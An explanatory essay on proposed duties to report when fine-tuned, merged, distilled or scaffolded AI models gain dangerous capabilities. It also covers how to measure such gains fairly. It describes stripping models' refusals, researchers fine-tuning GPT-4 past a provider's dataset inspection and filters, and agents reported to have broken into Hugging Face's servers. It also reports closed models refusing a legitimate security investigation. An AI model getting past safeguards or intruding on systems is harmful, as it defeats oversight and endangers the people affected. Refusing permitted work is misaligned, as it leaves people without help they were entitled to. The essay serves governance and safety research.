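# Notification duties when a modified AI model gains dangerous capability

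## Why a modified model's new capabilities can go unnoticed

Notification duties for modified AI models would require people who alter an existing model to tell someone when the result can do dangerous things that the original could not. A matching duty would require the organisation that trained the model to warn those who alter it about changes that it knows or suspects to be risky. The first duty exists mostly as a proposal, but EU law already requires some of the information covered by the second.

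Both duties concern foundation models, such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT series, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. The companies that build these models rarely have the staff or sector knowledge to turn them into a medical assistant, for example, so other people do it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines these downstream developers as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes a foundation model that another actor developed. EU guidelines call them "downstream modifiers", shortened here to "modifiers".

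### From developer to user

The original developer, meaning the organisation that trained a model, may publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download this "open-weight" model, usually from a model hub such as Hugging Face, and run or change it on their own hardware. Alternatively, the developer may keep the weights on its own servers or a cloud provider's and let customers adapt the model through a paid service such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. In either case, the modifier can offer the result to users, often inside an application. Modifiers of open-weight models can also upload their altered versions to the hub for others to alter again.

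*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds family trees with many generations of derivatives. Many modifiers therefore start from a model that someone else has already modified, and the company that trained the first model may never have heard of the people in between. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the stages of modification often take place in different jurisdictions as well. A rule that requires modifiers to notify the original developer has to specify which earlier model's developer that is.

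### What modifiers do to a model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts its weights for a task. It usually costs a small fraction of the original training, so individuals and start-ups can afford it. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out that writers use the term for updating every weight, for updating only some layers and for training a small add-on called an adapter.

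Merging combines the weights of several models into one, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average of them, number by number. According to *Model Merging* (2026), this works only when the original models are all fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Its experiments used 27 models from Hugging Face, all descended from the open-weight Mistral-7B. Someone who merges models may never have run any training, and may know the original models only from their developers' descriptions.

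Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model keeps much of the larger one's performance, runs on modest hardware, and needs nothing from the larger model except its answers. This complicates any duty that applies to "derived" models. Under the definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a model derives from another only if it inherits the other's weights, so a model trained from scratch on another's outputs would count as having no parent. A distilled model can also draw on models from two developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released distilled models built on other developers' base models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that these carry the base models' licence terms alongside the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence.

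A modifier can make a model more capable without changing its weights by connecting it to a search engine or web browser, or by writing a program around it (a scaffold) that feeds its output back in as the next instruction. A system that used to answer single questions can then work through a task of many steps. No file on a hub changes, even though the weights the original developer tested are now part of a more capable system.

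Other techniques fall between these four. Afdideh and colleagues list 48 in all. According to work they cite, some, such as editing individual facts inside a model, can change behaviour substantially with almost no computation. A law that listed techniques by name would be incomplete from the start.

### More able, or only more willing

Any of these changes can raise risk in two ways. One is a capability gain, an increase in what the model can do. For example, a security company might fine-tune an open-weight model on known software flaws so that it finds similar ones in clients' code. If this works, the new model finds flaws that the original missed, and an intruder could use it to find them too. Williams and colleagues stress that such a gain can come from entirely legitimate work.

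Removing a model's safeguards makes it comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse, but does not make it more capable. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scores models out of 100 on how consistently they refuse requests that a terrorist might make. According to the CBS News article *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, while a version with its refusals removed scored about 3. The benchmark does not test whether anyone could act on the answers.

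Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that a model's capability limits how much help it could give, while its disposition, meaning how readily it complies, determines how much of that help a user gets. He adds that removing a model's safeguards can make it perform worse.

A reporting duty written for one kind of change can therefore miss the other. If a law requires a report whenever a modified model scores markedly higher than its original on tests of dangerous skill, whoever made the stripped Llama would not have to report it, because it would score no higher and perhaps a little lower. (Testers could get a misleading result if they leave the original's refusals on, because the original would decline many of the questions and the stripped copy would appear to have gained skill.) If the law instead requires a report from anyone who tampers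 with safeguards, the security company would not have to report its newly skilled model, because the company left the safeguards alone.

Both changes can be deliberate or accidental, so intent does not distinguish them either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors can fine-tune a model for a harmful application or undo its safety training. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training, so the security company may have made both changes while knowing about only one.

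A capability gain is harder to notice from outside than the removal of safeguards. Most models stripped of safeguards are openly labelled that way. In autumn 2026, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories offering models as uncensored or free of safeguards. A private copy has no public label, but the original developer can at least foresee it and test its own model with the refusals off before release. (Hadley knows of no major open-weight developer that has published such a test.) The capabilities a modifier will add later depend on data and purposes that the developer has never seen, and nobody labels a coding assistant as having become better at hacking.

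### What each side knows

The original developer knows what data went into the model, how it ran the training and what its own tests found, but not what happened to the model afterwards. Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that any developer could predict every risky modification. The modifier knows exactly what changed but often cannot tell what the change did, because judging that requires a baseline record of what the original model could do on the same dangerous tasks. If that record exists, usually only the original developer has it.

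Information about a model passes between developers mainly through its model card, the page that describes it on a hub. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 of the cards had fields specific to safety. Often the content was little more than a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested it or when its safeguards failed. The number of downloads did not predict how detailed the documentation was, but the developer's habits did. Chae and colleagues also describe a "hidden heritage" problem, in which nobody discloses that a model learned from another model's outputs, so later users cannot tell where its behaviour came from. Less popular derivatives are unlikely to be better documented than the models in this sample.

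Less is known about a modified model each time it changes hands. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), organisations that take a fine-tuned model from a public hub have to decide whether to deploy, block or patch it without a full account of how its supplier made it. If the supplier did not notice a new capability, the organisation that deploys the model is unlikely to learn of it.

### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

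If a model's weights are open, the original developer sees nothing after the download. People run these models on their own machines, even offline, and developers cannot monitor what they ask, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story carried by WXXI News. Monitoring after release is also limited because versions are hard to trace once they spread, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

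In hosted fine-tuning, by contrast, the weights never leave the provider's servers. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the provider keeps the parameters and charges the customer separately for tuning the model and for using the result. The training examples and later queries therefore pass through the provider's systems, and the provider can refuse a dataset about pathogens or close the account. CBS News gives an example of such oversight in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic found people using its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Those people were using the model rather than modifying it, but a provider that hosts fine-tuning can observe its customers' activity in the same way.

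A provider can inspect a customer's fine-tuning data and still not recognize what it will teach the model. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and got past both the inspection of their dataset and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs. The provider also sees little of any scaffold that customers build on their own computers. Close monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, particularly if the provider stores their conversations for long periods.

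A modifier who has a model's weights may be better placed to find and fix a risk than one who works through a hosted service, because the hosted customer cannot look inside the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot investigate the modified version, whereas a hosting provider is generally better able to investigate than its customer. A notice from the modifier would therefore give a hosting provider relatively little information it could not find itself, but it might be the only way an open-weight developer learns of the risk. Modifiers who break the rules are also hardest to find when the weights are open.

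### Reports, warnings and their neighbours

Two kinds of notice would close the gap in knowledge from opposite ends. Two older instruments resemble them closely enough to cause confusion.

| Instrument | Who tells whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Upward report | A modifier tells the original developer, a regulator or both | After the modification, once a condition fixed in advance (the trigger) holds, whether or not anyone has come to harm |
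| Downward warning | The original developer tells modifiers | At release, or when it learns that some kind of change raises risk |
| Incident report | Whoever learns of a harmful event tells a developer or an authority | After the event |
| Licensing | An applicant asks an authority for permission | Before the activity starts, and it may not start without a yes |

Licensing in this sense has nothing to do with the copyright licence that accompanies a downloaded model.

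An upward report of a capability gain is easily confused with an incident report. Williams and colleagues include "reporting" among the duties that lawmakers might place on modifiers, but their example is a duty to record safety incidents and pass them to the original developer. A modifier could fully comply with that duty without ever mentioning that its model had become much better at designing toxins, provided nobody had yet used it for that. Williams and colleagues also suggest that developers might vet modifiers before granting them access, which is closer to licensing, except that a company decides instead of an authority. An upward report is less demanding than a licence because nobody waits for approval, but it also catches less because it depends on the modifier having noticed the gain.

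### The record of harm

Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that verified examples of modifiers causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce". They suggested this was because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused a given harm, and because press coverage focuses on the misuse of an AI system and not on whether someone had modified the underlying model. Their closest examples were deepfake pornography and disinformation. Modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion had made realistic fakes easier to produce, and they thought it plausible that some of the published cases involved such versions, but they could not show it.

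More evidence has appeared since then, but it is not much stronger. In May 2026, NPR could still gather only anecdotal evidence about altered models. Several accounts on X said they had made pornography with them, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. Hadley reports in his article that his organisation's tracker holds more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack, but he does not say that any of them involved a modified model. In the later benchmark report that CBS News covered, Tech Against Terrorism said it had found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Given the tracker, "the models" probably refers to the stripped models and not to AI in general.

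*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, Belfer Center, October 2026) treats a first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible event that has not yet happened.

Some uses of altered models are benign. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that a stripped model is not necessarily a harmful one. When OpenAI's agents broke into his company's servers in July 2026, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the investigation as an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead.

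None of the public cases, then, securely links a serious harm to a capability that a modifier added. It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because the conditions that hide a capability gain also hide its consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies tools for tracing the origin of harmful models in circulation as still needing development. Williams and colleagues sensibly advise policymakers to investigate whether harms came from modified versions before imposing duties on modifiers, but many of those investigations will be inconclusive until such tools exist.

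## Proposals that modifiers report capability gains

Several proposals come close to a duty to report capability gains, but each contains only part of one. Williams and colleagues include reporting and registration among the duties that lawmakers could place on modifiers. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), want original developers and modifiers to share the work of testing, and want modifiers to describe their models in a voluntary register. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which O'Brien, Ee and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, comes closest because its scheme directly concerns dangerous capabilities. However, the scheme is meant mainly for developers of the most advanced models.

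None of the arrangements in the table is law.

| Proposal | Who reports | What | When | To whom | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, reporting duty | Modifiers whom the law covers | "Certain information"; the example is safety incidents | After an incident, in the example | The original developer, an authority or both | Yes, if enacted |
| Williams and colleagues, registration | Modifiers whose change could have made the risk unacceptable | The model, the change and the intended use | After the change | An authority | Yes, if enacted |
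| Williams and colleagues, guidance | Any modifier | Incidents; possibly a suspected rise in risk | Promptly for incidents; before deployment for suspicions | The original developer | No |
| Hacker and Holweg, register | Anyone who modifies a general-purpose model | The modified model's core features | No fixed moment | A shared register | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues, disclosure scheme | Anyone who finds a dangerous capability | Evidence of the capability | Before the public learns of it | A government coordinator, who alerts other agencies | For some finders |

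### Registering a modification

Williams and colleagues describe a reporting duty that could cover capability gains, though their only example is reporting safety incidents. They also mention reporting "risks" in the summary of their preprint, but do not say what such a report would involve.

Modifiers could be required to register whether or not anyone has been harmed. Williams and colleagues describe two versions of this duty. In the simpler one, a modifier must register before altering any model above a set size, measured by training computation. An authority would then know who was working on powerful models, but not the results of their work. The version in their final recommendations applies after the change and to fewer people. It covers those who knowingly made a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards, and those with other reasons to believe that the risk could have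 become unacceptable, such as a marked gain in skill at high-risk tasks. They would tell the authority which model they had modified, what they had changed and what they intended to do with the result.

These modifiers would also have to show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it. One way is to show that the original developer's safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer had argued that its model was safe to release because it could not find unknown flaws in well-maintained software. If a security company's fine-tuned version can find them, the argument does not apply to that version. The company would then have to reduce the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted system.

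Proving something about risk is much more demanding than sending a notice, because the modifier may need evidence that only the original developer holds. A modifier who only had to report could send a page of facts and keep working. Williams and colleagues do not specify whether the modifier must wait for the authority to accept the proof. If the modifier must wait, the requirement would amount to a licence.

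Williams and colleagues recommend that governments first issue voluntary guidance and make sure that any rules for original developers also address later modification. They recommend duties on modifiers only if modified models cause enough harm despite these measures, and even then only for a small group.

The guidance would advise modifiers to choose models whose developers publish clear use policies and technical documentation and accept incident reports. It would also advise them to update that documentation, report incidents promptly and, where possible, avoid changes likely to raise risk. If they suspect a change has raised risk, they should assess the model, "potentially in coordination with the upstream developer", and deploy it only if they can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This is the closest Williams and colleagues come to proposing that modifiers report capability gains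 to developers, since a modifier who asks the developer for help has to explain what has changed. But the advice is voluntary, including the contact with the developer.

Guidance has advantages as a first step. It needs no new legislation, and it lets policymakers try out a requirement before making it compulsory. Modifiers could cite it when asking developers for information, and courts might consult it when deciding whether a modifier took reasonable care. Williams and colleagues concede that it may be hard to get thousands of modifiers, many of them with few resources, to follow it.

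The condition for moving beyond guidance is harder to defend because it depends on tracing harms to modified models, which is difficult without records of who modified what. Williams and colleagues note that light obligations such as registration would help regulators decide whether they need stricter ones. This is a reason to introduce simple registration earlier than their sequence allows.

### Testing both models

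A register entry that lists the model, the change and the intended use does not show whether the model gained capabilities, so someone has to compare it with the original. Hacker and Holweg, a legal scholar and a professor of operations management, make this comparison central to what they call federated compliance, in which original developers and modifiers divide the work of showing that a model meets its legal obligations. Testers run a set of tests on the original model, repeat them on the modified one and analyse the differences.

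They are meant to determine who is responsible for a fault. One of their examples is a chatbot, adapted from a general-purpose model, that assesses whether people qualify for car insurance and discriminates against some applicants. If the original model discriminates in the same way, its developer is responsible. If only the adapted version does, the fault lies in the fine-tuning data and the modifier is responsible. The same comparison would show a capability gain. If the original model fails a test of a dangerous skill and the modified one passes it under the same conditions, the modifier added the skill.

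Hacker and Holweg's division of labour would still miss many gains. They ask the original developer to test its model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier to test the adapted model in its intended setting. A company adapting a model for hospitals would measure how well it answers clinical questions, but nothing would lead the company to check whether medical training data had also made the model better at explaining how to culture a pathogen. To catch such a gain, both sides would have to run a common set of tests for dangerous skills, including skills unrelated to the modifier's business.

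The comparison also requires access to the unmodified model. This is easy with open weights, as long as someone still has a copy. With hosted fine-tuning, the modifier depends on the provider to keep the old version available. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference copies of their original models. They consider the file sizes, which range from gigabytes to terabytes, manageable. Developers would not have to upload their training data.

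Developers would have a legal reason to take part, because courts would presume that the original model was at fault if its developer had not deposited a reference copy. The developer could rebut this presumption with documents or by showing evidence in confidence to a neutral third party, so it would not have to give up its trade secrets. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that the presumption would need new legislation. The repository would also help with capability reports, because a reference copy would outlast the company that made it. A central store of closed models' weights would be an obvious target for thieves, however, a risk that Hacker and Holweg do not consider.

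The register for modifiers would accompany this repository. Entries would record the core features of each modified model, making its ancestry easier to trace and letting modifiers share safety information. Hacker and Holweg expect participation to signal a commitment to responsible practice, which would give careful companies a reason to join. However, they attach no legal presumption to a modifier's absence from the register, so careless companies would have no reason to join.

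Hacker and Holweg would also replace the current all-or-nothing treatment of modifiers under EU law with two levels of obligation. Anyone making a substantial modification would first have to evaluate whether it significantly alters the model's risks to public safety, fundamental rights or the stability of wider systems. Anyone making a minor one would analyse the likely consequences internally and keep records. Both levels require modifiers to assess and document their work, but the proposal does not add a duty to notify the original developer or a regulator when they find a capability gain.

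### Reporting the capability itself

O'Brien and colleagues propose reporting the dangerous capability itself. They adapt a practice from cybersecurity, in which people who discover a software flaw tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. "Finders" would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", chiefly agencies responsible for a particular kind of threat, who would assess the danger and prepare a response. Some finders would have a legal duty to report, and others could report voluntarily.

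They call these capabilities "dual-use" because they can serve defence as well as attack. Their definition comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which covered models that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples included making it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery of software flaws. Under this definition, a capability is worth reporting even if no one has misused it.

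Modifiers are marginal to the scheme. O'Brien and colleagues would prioritize the most advanced models, where they expect powerful new capabilities to appear first. In a footnote they add that people may draw similar capabilities out of older models through scaffolding and other improvements after training, and that the system may then need to collect reports from a wider set of finders. In one of their two worked examples, which is close to this situation, improvements to an open-source tool for biological design meaningfully boost pathogen design, and the scheme lets governments follow developments and gradually prepare countermeasures.

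A follow-up memo, IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, proposes that Congress give the coordinator's role to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Congress would also require developers of advanced models to report their test results for dual-use capabilities to the bureau. A small company that fine-tuned an older open-weight model would probably fall outside that requirement and could only report voluntarily.

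*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, recommends standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route each report to everyone affected. The proposal is for outside evaluators, and a capability gain is not exactly a flaw, but modifiers could use such a centre too. If a merged model combined the work of five developers, its maker would need to send one report instead of five. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Hacker and Holweg address this problem of notifying several developers.

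Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, issues voluntary guidance. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) divides responsibility for reducing the risks of open models among several actors, including the "model adapters" who fine-tune them. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) sets out 15 strategies from a workshop with the software platform GitHub. They include safety and misuse evaluations, channels for reporting incidents and standards for transparency reports, but none is specifically for reporting capability gains. Srikumar and colleagues observe that policymakers often overlook adapters, and suggest that this group may need closer attention as it matures because its changes could introduce new risks.

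### What a usable report would contain

None of the three items in Williams and colleagues' registration is a test result, so no one could judge a capability gain from them. Hacker and Holweg's comparison would supply a test result, but a recipient would also need to know who already has the model and what the modifier did not test. A usable report would have roughly the following entries.

| Entry | What the modifier states | Why the recipient needs it |
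|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The exact version, and every model that went into a merge | To find the right baseline and the other people who build on it |
| Change | The technique, the kind and amount of data, the computation, and any tools or scaffold | To judge how easily someone else could repeat it |
| Gain | Scores of the original and modified models on the same tests, with the same tools and number of attempts | To separate a new skill from a more thorough test |
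| Safeguards | Whether each model's refusals were on or off during testing, and whether they still work | To separate a gain in skill from a greater willingness to answer |
| Gaps | Dangerous skills that the modifier did not test | To avoid mistaking an untested skill for a safe one |
| Access | Who can use or download the modified model, and since when | To know whether withdrawing it would still help |
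| Purpose and precautions | The intended use and the steps taken to reduce risk | To decide whether anything more is necessary |
| Contact | A person who can answer questions | To resolve doubts quickly |

A company that fine-tunes a model to find software flaws might submit a report like this invented example. The company trained a named version of an open-weight model on 20,000 published descriptions of security flaws. On 200 test programs with planted flaws, the original model found 31 and the modified model found 88. Both were tested with refusals off and the same scaffold. The company has run no tests outside cybersecurity. The modified model runs only on the company's servers, and clients will get access next month.

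A report like this fits on one page, and the modifier already knows most of what goes in it, except the test scores. A modifier that has not run a comparison could still report the other entries and explain why it suspects a gain, and the recipient could then decide whether to run its own tests.

Some reports would contain dangerous information. If a report precisely described the data and methods that made a model better at designing pathogens, others could use it to do the same. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping reports private at first to give defenders as much time as possible to respond. Hacker and Holweg want their register to encourage openness, which suits a model that has become better at drafting contracts, but a gain in weapons-related skill should not be described in a detailed public entry. One solution would be to publish a short record that the modified model exists and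 send the sensitive entries to the recipient in confidence.

When a modifier should report depends on how it plans to release the model. If it will publish the weights, a report after the upload comes too late, because nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded. If the model stays on the modifier's servers, a short delay matters less, because the modifier can still restrict access. Williams and colleagues set no deadline for registration, but their advice to assess a suspected rise in risk before deployment is consistent with reporting before release. A sensible rule would have the modifier report once it has good reason to believe the model's capability has increased, and before anyone outside the organisation gets the model.

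### Who should receive the report

The original developer can use a report most quickly because it has the baseline results and knows the model well enough to repeat the modifier's tests. If the gain is real, the developer can warn others who are adapting the same model and adjust its next release. A hosting provider can also close the modifier's account, and many providers already monitor customers' changes.

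But that power gives modifiers a reason to stay silent, since they could lose access to the model their business depends on if they report honestly. Many original developers also sell products that compete with those of their modifiers. A start-up that reported its training data, methods and planned use would be revealing its business plan to a larger rival.

Hacker and Holweg's method creates a further conflict of interest because their comparison decides who is responsible for a fault. An original developer that receives a report of a dangerous skill has a financial reason to conclude that the modifier added it, while the modifier has a financial reason to conclude that the original model already had it, so neither is well placed to judge the question alone.

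Sometimes a modifier has no suitable developer to notify. The company may have gone out of business or abandoned the model, or the immediate parent model may come from an anonymous Hugging Face account. An open-weight developer that is still in business can test the reported gain but cannot withdraw the modified version.

A regulator could order a company to withdraw a model or restrict access to it, even if the original developer is gone or unwilling to help. It can also alert the hospitals, software makers or health agencies that would have to deal with an attack. Williams and colleagues consider this direct power to intervene the main advantage of placing duties on modifiers.

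Regulators may lack the ability to judge the reports. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that Congress fund the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, so that more agencies could run evaluations or take part in companies' evaluations. This implies that most agencies could not do so at the time. The Federation of American Scientists, which also published the follow-up memo, says it is unclear who leads the response to particular AI threats. A report could therefore reach the government without reaching anyone responsible for acting on it.

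Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. If only one in a thousand of the 1.86 million Hugging Face models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* prompted a report, they would have about 1,900 to assess. Many of the experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues considered current definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions can lead companies to file too many reports, to avoid liability, or too few, for fear that a report will fall outside legal protections. They cite the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material, as an example of a system that has had trouble managing the volume of reports it receives.

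A coordinator between the two would address several of these problems. It could pass the technical details to the original developer without revealing the modifier's commercial plans, identify the developers of a merged model, and send the few serious cases to the right agency. The shortage of expertise would remain, because the coordinator would need staff who understand the tests, but governments would have to build that expertise only once.

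The best recipient therefore depends on how the modifier got the model. If the provider hosts the fine-tuning, it can act on a report at once, so it is the natural first recipient, with a copy to the coordinator in serious cases. Williams and colleagues also consider requiring providers to monitor customers' modifications and report prohibited ones to the regulator, which would not depend on customers' honesty. If the weights are open, the report should go to the coordinator or regulator first, because the original developer has no control over the modified model and may no longer exist.

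### Modifiers who will not report

Someone who fine-tunes a model to attack people will not tell the authorities that it works, so the costs of a reporting duty would fall on honest companies.

Srikumar and colleagues distinguish reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions, from deliberate misuse. They argue that product-safety rules should also address recklessness, while deliberate misuse may call for spending on public safety and preparedness. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that up-to-date information about a model and its modifications can help prevent accidents, but that guarding against catastrophic misuse may require extensive testing of some models. On this view, a reporting duty is meant for modifiers such as a security company that improves a model for its clients without thinking about intruders, and the duty is not defective because it fails to stop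 a determined attacker.

Reports from honest modifiers can also help against malicious ones. If a company discovers that a modest amount of ordinary training data makes a model much better at finding software flaws, an attacker can probably produce the same improvement. By reporting the discovery, the company would let the original developer and the government know what to expect. In O'Brien and colleagues' example, governments likewise use the report of a biodesign tool to prepare countermeasures against anyone with similar tools.

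This reply is convincing only if honest modifiers reach a dangerous capability before malicious ones do, or at about the same time. That seems likely for cybersecurity, where many legitimate companies want models that can find flaws. It is less likely for skills with few peaceful uses, because hardly any honest companies would work on them. Nobody knows well how often honest modifiers get there first. Williams and colleagues suggest further research on who modifies models and how often different changes raise risk.

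O'Brien and colleagues would accept evidence from anyone, not only modifiers, and they urge developers of advanced models to set up clear procedures for independent researchers. An outsider who tests a suspicious model from a public hub could therefore report what its maker concealed. But outsiders could not test a private copy on an attacker's own computer, and they would not learn of any gain that its owner never revealed.

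### Modifiers who cannot afford to

Small modifiers can find it expensive to determine whether they have anything to report, even though filing the notice costs little. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation tends to weigh most heavily on small firms. Some might leave the market or never enter it, which would strengthen the largest companies, and others might ignore the rules because they lack the resources to comply or think they are unlikely to be caught. There may also be too few experts to produce good safety cases for many firms.

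One reply is to ask less of small modifiers. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could add their changes to the original developer's documentation instead of writing their own. Hacker and Holweg would let small firms that adapt ready-made models use a shorter procedure. These firms would consider the consequences for everyone the model affects, follow an established code of conduct and fill in documentation templates. Their liability for harm would not depend on their size.

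This keeps costs down, but a shorter procedure is less likely to reveal a gain. A three-person company can think carefully about its customers and still not know that its model has become better at designing toxins, because only a test would show that. Company size is also a poor guide to danger, since fine-tuning is cheap.

A second reply is to require reports only of gains that the modifier knows about or suspects. Small firms could then comply at almost no cost. But a firm could avoid the duty by never testing its model, so the rule would discourage testing. A law could instead require a minimum set of tests, but somebody would have to pay for them.

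The cost of testing could fall on those best able to pay it. Williams and colleagues suggest that original developers provide or recommend tests for modified models. If a developer published a standard set of tests with its own model's scores, a modifier would have to run the set only once, on its own version. For hosted models, the provider could run the tests whenever a customer finished a fine-tuning job. For open-weight models, a public body could run them for small firms, perhaps using the reference copies in Hacker and Holweg's repository. This would still cost money, but small modifiers would no longer have to design evaluations of bioweapons knowledge, which they should not do alone.

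Small firms may also fear the consequences of reporting. A company that documents a dangerous gain creates evidence against itself, and under Hacker and Holweg's scheme the same comparison would help a court assign blame. Stanford CRFM recommends that AI providers protect researchers who report flaws responsibly. Modifiers would need similar protection, such as a rule that reporting promptly cannot by itself lead to a fine or the loss of access to the original model. Such a rule could still leave the modifier liable for any harm the model later causes.

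## How a capability gain would be measured

Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original and the modified model. This comparison reveals a capability gain only if the gap between the scores is larger than chance would produce. A careless comparison can show a false gain or miss a real one.

### Running both models

The security company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to find flaws in its clients' software first has to choose tests. These should measure the skills an attacker would want, whether or not the company sells them. Hacking tests often use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to recover a hidden string (the "flag") from a practice system or file. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of these tasks. One set, InterCode CTF, comes from a competition for high-school students.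 The researchers dropped its 10 unsolvable tasks and split the other 90, keeping 54 for improving the system and 36 for the final test. Without that split, a model could score higher because it had practised on the test questions, and the improvement might not carry over to new ones.

In a capture-the-flag cybersecurity test, the model succeeds if it recovers the flag. Biology tests rarely have such a clear measure of success. They rely heavily on written questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and a good written answer is weaker evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

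The company then has to run both models with equal elicitation. Elicitation is a tester's effort to get the best performance from a model through the wording of the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the number of steps allowed in each attempt. Wei and colleagues raised the scores of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, without changing its weights, by allowing up to 10 attempts at each task instead of one and up to 30 rounds of commands instead of 10. Scores rose more slowly as these limits increased.

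They scored each task by running it 12 times and calculating the chance that at least one of *k* runs, picked at random from the 12, had succeeded. A model that solves a task in one run out of 12 scores 8% if *k* is 1 and 83% if *k* is 10. A modifier that gave the original model one attempt and its own version ten could therefore report a rise from 8% to 83% on that task, even if it had not changed the model.

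For the same reason, published scores make a poor baseline. Wei and colleagues list the number of attempts that different testers allowed: 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 10 when the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1. The security company should run the original model itself, using the same settings as for its own version and turning refusals off in both.

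Testing both models with identical settings can still favour one of them. If the company has spent weeks refining a prompt for its fine-tuned version, that prompt may work badly with the original and exaggerate the gain. Putting equal effort into a prompt for each model would be fairer. If the modification is a tool or scaffold, the original has to run without it while everything else stays the same. A second baseline, in which the original uses a scaffold that anyone can download, would then be useful, because an attacker would not start from the bare model.

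### Deciding whether the difference is real

Suppose the original model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and the fine-tuned model answers 52. Another 100 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set that testers could have asked. The standard error measures the uncertainty from this sampling. It is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on the whole set.

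For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This gives 4.9 percentage points for the original model and 5.0 for the fine-tuned one. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or 7.0 points, so the 12-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors. Two equally capable models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors, which equally capable models would exceed 5% of the time. The 12-point gap is below that threshold, so the result is inconclusive.

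With 400 questions and the same percentages, the standard errors halve and the gap is about 3.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

These calculations don't account for both models answering the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so Miller recommends taking the difference question by question (a paired comparison). Suppose that both models get 33 of the 100 questions right and both get 41 wrong. The fine-tuned model alone gets 19 right, and the original alone gets 7. The totals are still 52 and 40, but the comparison now depends on the 26 questions where the models differ. The standard error of the gap falls to 5.0 points, so the gap is now about 2.4 standard errors, with no added questions.

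| Questions | Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Range of true gains that fits the data (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Independent | 7.0 points | 1.7 | −1.7 to 25.7 points |
| 100 | Paired | 5.0 points | 2.4 | 2.2 to 21.8 points |
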